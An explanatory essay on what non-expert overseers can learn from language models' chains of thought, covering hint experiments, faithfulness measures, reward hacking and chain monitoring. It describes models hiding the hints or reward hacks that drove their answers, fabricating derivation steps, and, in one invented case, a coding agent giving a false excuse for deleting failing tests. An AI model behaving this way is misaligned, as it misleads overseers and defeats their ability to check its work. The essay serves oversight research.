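# Can an Overseer Who Does Not Know the Subject Learn Anything from a Model's Chain of Thought?

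## What is a chain of thought, and what would make it a useful diagnostic?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between receiving a problem and giving its final answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model will typically write that it needs the third side, apply Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, and add the three lengths before answering 30 cm. Barez, Wu and colleagues, who give this example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, warn against taking such steps as an account of how the model works. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat the chain as a means of interpreting the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems.

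Most adults can check the triangle. An overseer is the person who must decide whether to accept, reject or act on a model's output. Their task is harder when the output is a derivation in quantum chemistry and they could neither produce the answer nor verify it alone.

### From prompting to reinforcement learning

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can use steps it has already written to produce later ones. Researchers first took advantage of this through prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues put a few solved problems, including the intermediate steps, into the prompt, and sufficiently large models then wrote their own steps for a new problem. They defined a chain of thought as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning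 steps" leading to the final answer. They thought one advantage was that problems needing more steps would get more computation. Other researchers soon found that adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" to the question could be enough, without any solved examples, as the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards some of the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like those. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent thinking about each problem.

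The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method a few months later. Its first model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned without human-written reasoning to imitate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training rewarded the model for a correct final answer, which a program checked by matching the answer or running the code, and for using the correct format, with the reasoning placed between markers.

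The arithmetic of the training shows how little the wording of the chain counts. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its score is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two attempts out of eight are right, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all eight have the correct format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt according to that attempt's score. A false step in a chain that reaches the right answer is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many problems, training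 favors helpful steps because they appear more often in successful attempts, but "helpful" here means helpful to the score. The formula does not depend on whether a person could follow the text or whether the text accurately describes what the model did.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero's chains of thought as hard to read and prone to mixing languages, mainly English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples written in a conversational style, then added a reward for keeping to one language. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this reward slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for readability. This is only one model and the drop was small, but it shows that readability was a separate target that the developer gave up some performance to reach. A reader should therefore not take a fluent chain as evidence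 that the reasoning behind it is good.

Newer models still have this problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points to a recent report on misaligned agents in which OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

Another difficulty is honesty, because training a chain of thought to please its readers may also teach the model what to leave out. OpenAI said in 2024 that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto o1's chain of thought if the chain was to remain useful for monitoring. Avoiding this training removes one pressure on the model to conceal its reasoning, but does not reward it for being candid.

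### What overseers actually see

The word "reasoning" now refers to several kinds of text. The raw chain is the text as the model generated it. A reasoning summary is a shortened account of the raw chain, often written by another model. A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is fixed. The explanation in a chatbot's reply is usually post-hoc, since the model has already worked out the answer in the chain. A raw chain can also be post-hoc, if the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the first step.

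Users of the leading commercial models do not see the raw chain. OpenAI began this practice with o1, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring an unpolished chain that it did not want to show users. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw chain. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models it is off by default, and the model may refuse a request to set out its internal reasoning in the reply. According to the mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the raw text, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, stays hidden, and a summary is available only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* also offers summaries on request, and advises developers who get an unexpected answer to use the summary to see how the model reached it and steer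 the model towards the right result. These settings are for developers who build on the models, and people using the finished product see only what the developer passes on.

There are two main exceptions. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, give access to the raw chain. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the chain from the company's open-weight model. Selected outsiders can also see hidden chains. Davies and Bearman mention a pilot risk assessment in early 2026 for which developers shared raw chains with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

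An ordinary overseer who reads a summary depends on it to represent the chain properly, and on the chain to represent what the model did. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a short summary can easily omit a hesitation or an abandoned attempt, which may be just the detail that would have made a reader suspicious. Some summaries contain very little. In OpenAI's sample, a model has to name the capital of France, and the summary describes Paris as a well-known fact and mentions possibly adding a hint of the city's charm. A reader learns something about the style of the reply but nothing about how the model retrieved the name.

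Outsiders also depend on the developers for information about how trustworthy the hidden chains are. Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information:

- whether qualified third parties can inspect the raw chains and the relevant details of the model's architecture;
- how legible the chains are;
- how well they reflect the model's actual reasoning;
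- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system;
- how much a monitor gains from reading the chain over watching the model's actions alone.

No developer reported all five, although each was reported by at least one. Most of the figures come from private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chains compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, but found its chains still legible and informative.

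### Three questions an overseer may ask

An overseer may want to know whether the answer is right, how the model reached it, or whether the model is misbehaving, for instance by cheating or sabotaging the task. A chain of thought can help with one of these questions and be useless for the others. A model that finds the answer key in a folder and copies from it gets the right answer by cheating. If a model works honestly through a long algebra problem but drops a minus sign, it gets the wrong answer, and a monitor looking for misconduct would rightly find nothing.

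A chain of thought must also meet a different standard for each of the three questions. A reader can sometimes judge the answer without knowing how the model reached it. For example, a reader who knows Pythagoras's theorem can check each line of the triangle derivation and confirm that the perimeter is 30 cm, even if the model had simply memorised the number. For a reader who cannot check it, the derivation is only a sign that the answer may be right, much like a confident tone of voice, and its worth depends on how often such signs accompany right answers. A valid proof does not help a reader understand how the model reached its answer if the model did something else. Detecting misbehaviour can require less than either of these tasks, because one revealing sentence may be enough even for a reader who understands none of the surrounding chemistry.

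Three properties of explanations correspond roughly to these demands. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. Plausibility is how well it convinces its reader. A monitor is a person or model that reads another model's chain or actions and flags problems, and monitorability is how well the monitor can tell from the available evidence what the model is doing. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes monitorability more loosely, as whatever makes a system easier or harder to monitor.

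Invented cases show that an explanation can have any of the three without the other two.

Suppose a model solves a problem in private shorthand, half English and half Chinese, and every symbol records a step the answer depended on. This chain of thought is faithful, but it convinces nobody, and a monitor cannot tell from it what the model is doing.

A chain of thought can be plausible without showing how the model reached its answer. For example, a model reading chest scans may have learned that scans from one hospital usually show cancer. It diagnoses cancer because it recognises the hospital's label in the corner of the image, then writes a textbook paragraph about the shape of a nodule. A doctor may well find the paragraph convincing, but no monitor could discover the shortcut from it.

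A chain of thought can be monitorable even when the reasons it gives are false. For example, a coding agent that cannot get its program to pass a set of tests might write that the tests are out of date and that it will delete them. The excuse is obviously false, since the tests were written that same morning, but a monitor can still flag the stated intention to delete them.

Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly than this, requiring an explanation both to reflect the model's decision process and to be sound reasoning. There is a good case for keeping these requirements apart here, because a truthful record of bad reasoning is one of the most useful things an overseer could receive, yet it would count as unfaithful under the stricter definition. The evidence so far shows that real chains leave out what influenced the answer too often to be taken on trust.

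Researchers have been most hopeful about using chains of thought to monitor for misconduct. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues recommend watching chains for "the intent to misbehave", but concede that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor this way may be fragile. Guan and colleagues offer some support in *Monitoring Monitorability*, where monitors that could read the chain did better than monitors that saw only actions. Neither claim implies that the chain can show that an answer is correct.

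### The expertise gap

An expertise gap exists when the overseer could neither produce the answer nor verify it alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) presents an experimental design built around non-experts who understand the task and mean well, but lack some skill or knowledge they need to perform it reliably or oversee a model that performs it. The gap depends on both the person and the task, and job titles are a poor guide to it. When the team recruited five people to answer exam questions, one scored 84% without help, against 57% for the other four. The team excluded that participant from the results because someone who already knows the material cannot show how people without that knowledge would perform.

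The best-known measure of the gap is GPQA, a set of graduate-level, "Google-proof" multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues released in 2023. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts reached 34% even with access to the web. Each question has four options, so the non-experts scored only nine percentage points above the 25% expected from blind guessing.

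Models have since passed both groups. In September 2024 o1 scored about 77% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, and beat the PhD-holders whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, dropped the test from its main index in September because the leading models were scoring near the maximum. The comparison with humans is approximate, because the human figures come from the wider GPQA set and the model scores from Diamond, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

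If a non-expert is right on 34% of such questions and the model on 96%, a non-expert who overruled the model at every disagreement would replace a right answer with a wrong one on at least 62% of the questions, and correct a wrong answer on at most 4%. Even specialists, at 65%, are well behind the model. An overseer needs some way to pick out the few answers the model gets wrong, and the chain of thought is the obvious place to look.

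### Measuring what a sign is worth

Whether a convincing chain helps with this depends on a comparison that is easy to overlook. It is not enough that right answers usually come with convincing chains. Wrong answers must come with them much less often. The likelihood ratio expresses the comparison in one number: how often a sign appears when a claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the sign is worthless. To apply it, one converts the initial probability into odds and multiplies:

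odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1, and its chain looks convincing to a certain reader for 90% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, so a convincing chain raises the odds to 4.8 to 1 and should raise the reader's confidence from 80% to about 83%. If the chain looked convincing for only 15% of wrong answers, the ratio would be 6, the odds would rise to 24 to 1, and confidence should rise to 96%. The table applies both cases to 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

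| | Convincing for 75% of wrong answers | Convincing for 15% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 6 |
| Right answers with a convincing chain | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong answers with a convincing chain | 150 | 30 |
| Chance that an answer with a convincing chain is right | 83% | 96% |
| False trust, if the reader accepts all convincing chains | 17% | 4% |
| Chance that an answer with an unconvincing chain is right | 62% | 32% |

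The bottom row matters most for a decision. With the weaker sign, an answer whose chain looks bad is still more likely right than wrong. An overseer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore accept the answer however the chain looks, so reading it doesn't help them decide. With the stronger sign, a bad-looking chain is a reason to reject the answer.

The starting probability also matters, and on real work it can be far below 80%. GPT-6 Astra fully satisfied the graders on only 33.2% of the tasks in GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents that Artificial Analysis added to its index when it removed GPQA. Starting from 33.2%, a ratio of 1.2 would raise confidence to 37%, and a ratio of 6 would raise it to 75%. The starting probability may be even lower for misconduct. If one transcript in 1,000 contained sabotage, a warning sign with a ratio of 6 would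 raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.6%. That might be enough reason to check the transcript again, but it would hardly be enough to accuse the model of sabotage.

A likelihood ratio also depends on the reader. A chemist may spot most of the wrong derivations that impress a layperson, so the same set of chains might have a ratio of 6 for the chemist and 1.2 for the layperson. The layperson cannot discover the ratio by reading more carefully, because estimating it requires a set of problems whose answers somebody already knows.

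## Does the text mention what actually moved the answer?

Researchers can check a model's answer against a key, but they have no key for faithfulness, because nobody can look inside a large model and read off why it answered as it did. Instead, they introduce a known cause. They add a hint to a question, check that the answer changed, and then search the chain of thought for any mention of the hint.

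### The hint experiment

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) sets out the procedure in detail. As an invented example, suppose the question is which element has the highest first ionisation energy (the energy it takes to remove one electron from an atom), and the options are (A) neon, (B) fluorine, (C) helium and (D) hydrogen. The right answer is helium.

1. The researcher asks the question as it stands, and the model answers C.
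2. The researcher asks again, adding a line that a Stanford professor of chemistry believes the answer is A. The model now answers A.
3. The researcher keeps the case, because the answer moved to the hinted option. If the model had stayed with C or moved to B, the researcher would have dropped it.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the second chain and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

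Suppose the second chain runs like this: ionisation energy rises from left to right across a row of the periodic table; neon stands at the end of its row and has a full outer shell, which holds its electrons tightly; so the answer is neon. The chemistry before the conclusion is true, and the professor appears nowhere. The judge marks the chain as unfaithful. The admission rate is then

admission rate = kept cases whose chain acknowledges the hint / all kept cases.

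The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint is the most likely cause of the change in the answer. But a model that gives two options similar probabilities may switch between them by chance, and in that case a chain of thought that leaves out the hint would be accurate.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Barez and colleagues recount that Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

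In 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two reasoning models and six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader cannot take a long chain as a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

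Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning made the models rely on hints more, yet they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar result in arithmetic. Three quarters of the hints in training were correct, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow wrong hints increasingly often, but its chains of thought seldom mentioned the hints. A scoring formula like DeepSeek's gives no credit for mentioning the copying. Four changes to the training method made the model mention the hints substantially more often.

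### Newer models, and what counts as an admission

Young gave 12 open-weight models the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. They changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size.

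Some of this large apparent improvement on 2025 comes from the way of measuring. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier experiment and 74.8% in this one. Young suggests three reasons: the hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The choice of judge greatly affects the measured rate, even when the chains are identical. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study, compares three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases and reports overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The lowest rate comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. The highest comes from a procedure that passed any chain containing a telltale phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and sent only the remaining chains to a panel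 of three models. The table gives these two rates for each of the five kinds of hint that consist of added text.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
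| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The chains almost always mention the professor, but by Sonnet's judgement they rest the answer on the professor in only about half of the cases. A chain might note the professor's opinion, then argue for the same option as though the opinion had played no part. Whether that counts as candid depends partly on the definition used, and so does which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the phrase search and seventh by Sonnet's judgement.

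Most users never see the chain, which is a bigger problem for them because the final reply often omits hints that the chain mentions. A rough keyword count found hints mentioned in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of final replies. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains and in none of its replies.

The wording of these hints also makes them easy to notice. An assistant that searches a user's email before answering encounters subtler cues in less obvious places. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, several of them released in 2026, on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models either read a plain summary of the user's leanings or had to infer them from raw material such as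 emails. The cue came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a search of the user's files. A chain of thought passed only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling a model that its reasoning would be monitored did not reliably close the gap. A second judge gave every model a higher rate but found the same overall pattern, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the individual percentages.

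There are no comparable figures for the leading closed models. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic and OpenAI both report on faithfulness but measure it differently. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in its more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra is less faithful than its predecessor in some scenarios.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

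Hint experiments show what happens when someone tries to mislead a model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for unfaithful chains of thought in answers to ordinary questions. It uses 4,834 pairs of questions that differ only in the order of the things compared, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself.

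One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents, and again answered no. The model answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might accept it, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards "no" and changed its interpretation of "south of" to justify that answer.

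The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, in a direction that matched the model's general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget on 0.04% (two pairs). When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified. Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not settled the cause. Reversing a question might lead a model to recall different facts, which would produce ordinary mistakes rather than unfaithful reasoning. But they also found traces of the lean inside the models before the reasoning began.

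Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention three quarters of the hints in one experiment, yet it contradicted itself on almost none of the question pairs in another. These results are compatible because the two percentages have different denominators. The hint experiment counts only cases in which an outside influence had already changed the answer, whereas the paired questions include everything the model answered normally. The paired test also catches only bias strong enough to produce systematic contradictions. The 25% admission rate therefore means that when something improper sways the model, the chain will probably not mention it, but it does not mean that 75% of ordinary chains are false.

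Reversed questions catch only one kind of failure. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a broader search, without planted hints, for unfaithful chains. The search also found chains that contained no false reasons but left out important parts of the decision.

### An incomplete chain need not be a false one

A chain that omits the hint may still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. In the ionisation example, the professor's opinion may have led the model to look for points in neon's favour, and those points may then have produced the answer. The chain would leave out how the search began, as human explanations often do, but correctly record the rest.

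Several kinds of evidence, mostly from small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, suggest that a chain can contribute to the answer even when it fails the hint test. Replacing such chains with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In a causal analysis, part of a hint's influence also passed through the chain even when the chain never mentioned the hint.

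Their other experiment is less persuasive. They drew many chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one acknowledged the hint. For Google's Gemma-3-4b, this approached 90% with 16 chains when the hint was a professor's opinion. They take this as a sign that single chains are merely incomplete. But if each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time, and someone who read a single chain would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Extra chains made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or in visual markings.

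Some chains of thought contain fabricated steps, which is worse than leaving something out. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8.

A third possibility is that the derivation is sound but the model did not find the answer that way. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes an algebra question that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong unaided. Given a hint pointing to the correct option, the model wrote a flawless-looking derivation of it and did not mention the hint. The derivation may satisfy a reader who can check the algebra, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the model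 could solve the next problem without help. Such silence about helpful hints may be common. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint experiments test only for failures, which become rarer as models stop following planted hints. They propose measuring whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict the model's decision in a similar case, as it should if the model really decided for the reasons it gives.

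In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then sees another patient who differs in one or two features, such as age, and guesses what the first model will decide. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

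normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is the share of errors removed, 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 altered cases about health, business and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Raw chains of thought supported the same conclusion as the explanations written for users. This is good evidence that what models write about themselves is informative.

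The gain predictors get from reading a model's explanations is weaker evidence that models have special insight into their own decisions. When the predictors instead read explanations from an unrelated model that had happened to give the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 family. The model's own explanations were consistently better, but the unrelated model's provided roughly nine tenths of the gain. Most of the value seems to come from giving sensible grounds for the answer, which another competent model can also do.

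Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let the car continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve. The gain averaged only 6% on such dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes cases.

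The predictors in this study were language models rather than people, and the tasks were mostly yes-or-no decisions about short lists of attributes. An overseer who doesn't know the subject more often faces a long derivation with a single right answer. A reader may also be able to predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is correct. For example, they may learn that the model will change its diagnosis if the patient is ten years older, but not know whether it should.

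### Testing the tests

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers using different measures of faithfulness, which they can rarely check against the truth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) built tasks that allow such a check. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, the model's output in these tasks shows which intermediate computations the model must have done. Some tests of faithfulness disturb the chain to see whether the answer changes. Angdembay and colleagues report that, when checked this way, these tests did worse than chance at telling faithful chains from unfaithful ones.

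This result weakens the figures of 20% to 60% that Zaman and Srivastava obtained by replacing chains with an ellipsis, because they used that kind of test. It does not affect the admission rates of Chen and Young, though those have other problems, because those experiments planted the cause and compared the answers with and without it. The contradictions that Arcuschin found and the predictions in Mayne's study do not depend on disturbing the chain either. *Enhancing Understanding* cautions that the result may be specific to the tasks that Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed.

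Angdembay and colleagues found much the same when they used human judgement as the standard. Annotators had labelled 1,303 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. On the 633 chains from the two open-weight models, the team tested a common measure that removes one step at a time to see whether the answer changes. It scored 0.35, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest that a model which has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its answer doesn't change and the measure wrongly marks the chain as unfaithful.

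The labels for the full set also let us estimate how much an overseer could learn about correctness from faithfulness. Annotators judged 682 of the 789 chains with right answers to be faithful (86%), and 281 of the 514 with wrong answers (55%). The likelihood ratio is 0.86 / 0.55, or about 1.6. If a model is right 80% of the time, learning for certain that a chain is faithful would raise confidence in its answer to 86%. Learning that it is unfaithful would lower confidence to about 54%, which still leaves the answer more likely right than wrong. Other models would give other numbers, but these show that a chain can faithfully report the reasoning behind an answer even when that reasoning is mistaken.

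The best detector in the study was another language model, which read each chain of thought without seeing the correct answer. It scored 0.83 on chains that led to a right answer but only 0.68 on those that led to a wrong one, which is when an overseer most needs a warning.

### Reading reasons without the expertise

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that something irrelevant decided the model's answer, and the chain mentions no such influence. If the model's chains mention such influences 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, and never mention them falsely, the overseer should lower that estimate to about 16%. If they mention them 90% of the time, as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's did, the estimate should fall to about 2%. The overseer cannot learn this rate from the chain. It varies with the model, the kind of influence and its source, and measuring it takes an experiment.

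An expert can also notice that the stated reasons don't support the answer. A chemist who reads the argument for neon will see that it never compares neon with helium, which is above it in the same column and holds its electrons more tightly. Even without knowing about the professor, the chemist may then wonder where the answer came from. A layperson sees true statements followed by a conclusion that seems to fit. Looking the statements up would only make the argument more convincing, because any textbook would confirm them.

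An overseer can spot some warning signs without knowing any chemistry. If they suspect that a remark in the prompt swayed the model, they can delete it and ask again, though this does not help with an influence nobody has thought of. Anyone who sees both of Gemini's answers about the river and the salt flat can tell that one must be wrong. A careful reader can also notice when a chain and its answer disagree. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, repeatedly challenged Qwen3-32B after it had answered a question correctly. In one exchange about where tonsillar tissue occurs, the user asked only whether the model was sure. In its chain, the model worked through the options again and concluded that C was right, but it then answered D. When the model first switched to a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question, its chain still supported the right one about half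 the time.

When the chain settled on one option and the model answered with another, Li and colleagues regenerated the answer to match the chain. This made more right answers wrong than it corrected. After repeated challenges, the chain often contained the user's wrong suggestion as well as the correct option. An overseer who spots a mismatch between the chain and the answer has good reason to distrust the answer, but still needs someone who knows anatomy to say which option is right.

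## How much of the work is done in the text, and can readers see which steps mattered?

Hint experiments show whether a chain of thought mentions a cause that a researcher planted, but they reveal little about whether the model needed the rest of the chain. The model may have depended on every line, or it may have written the lines to fit an answer it would have given anyway. Researchers test this by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

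### Tampering with the chain

Take the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm again. The model writes that it needs the third side, works out 13 cm, and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. A researcher can tamper with this chain in four ways:

- **Cut it short.** The researcher stops the chain before the 13 cm appears and makes the model answer at once. If it still answers 30 cm, it did not need the later lines.
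- **Insert a mistake.** The researcher changes 13 cm to 14 cm and lets the model continue. An answer of 31 cm shows that the model used the written number.
- **Paraphrase it.** The researcher rewrites the lines in other words with the same meaning. If the answer changes, the model was relying on some feature of the wording that a reader would not count as part of the argument.
- **Replace it with filler.** The researcher puts a row of dots where the chain was. If the model does just as well, it did not need the content of the chain, though it may have needed the extra computation that comes with extra tokens.

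Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, before the first reasoning models. They found that on many tasks, larger models depended less on their chains than smaller ones did (recounted in Xin 2026, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*). If that held generally, chains would become less informative as models improved.

However, a model that still reaches 30 cm after the researcher plants 14 cm in its chain may have either ignored the chain or corrected the error. In a 2026 experiment that Xin cites, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal injected errors into the mathematical chains of 13 models and found that the larger models lost much less accuracy than the smaller ones.

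Some small models pick the same option, such as A, almost regardless of the question, so their answer stays the same however badly a researcher damages the chain, which makes them look unfaithful. When Bentham and colleagues corrected for this bias in 2024, small models looked far less unfaithful. But the corrected measure also correlated closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, meaning that accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models), so it may have been measuring ability instead.

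### A task in which every step has one right value

Xin avoided some of this ambiguity with a simple task. Four boxes hold the letters A to D. The model reads a list of swaps, writes out the full arrangement after each one, then gives the final arrangement. If the boxes start as A B C D, swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B A C D, and then swapping boxes 2 and 3 gives B C A D.

To test whether the model uses what it has written, Xin replaces one arrangement with a false one and lets the model continue. If the first step now reads D A C B, a model that relies on its text will apply the second swap to that and answer D C A B, while a model that tracked the boxes internally will answer B C A D. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess would be right 4.2% of the time.

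Xin ran 25 open-weight models on 1,800 problems, each with 2 to 24 swaps. The table gives the results for the Qwen3 models that were trained further after their initial training on text.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Answer follows the false step | Right with written steps, 24 swaps | Right without written steps, 2 swaps | Right without written steps, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
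| 1.7 billion | 85% | 45% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 85% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 94% | 69% | 45% | 5% |
| 14 billion | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 58% | 4% |

Here the larger models depended on their chains more, the opposite of Lanham's finding. The same rise appeared in two other families, from 27% to 98% in Google's Gemma 3 and from 7% to 73% in Meta's Llama 3. Part of the rise reflects ability, since a model that cannot keep track of the boxes cannot carry an error forward. Xin therefore looked separately at problems where the model's own chain had no mistakes up to the point of the edit. On these, the smallest Qwen3 model followed the false step 44% of the time, and the largest still did so nearly always.

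The last column explains much of the disagreement with Lanham. Without writing the steps, even the largest model did no better than chance once a problem had four swaps. On many ordinary benchmark questions, a large model can produce the answer directly, so damage to the chain matters less.

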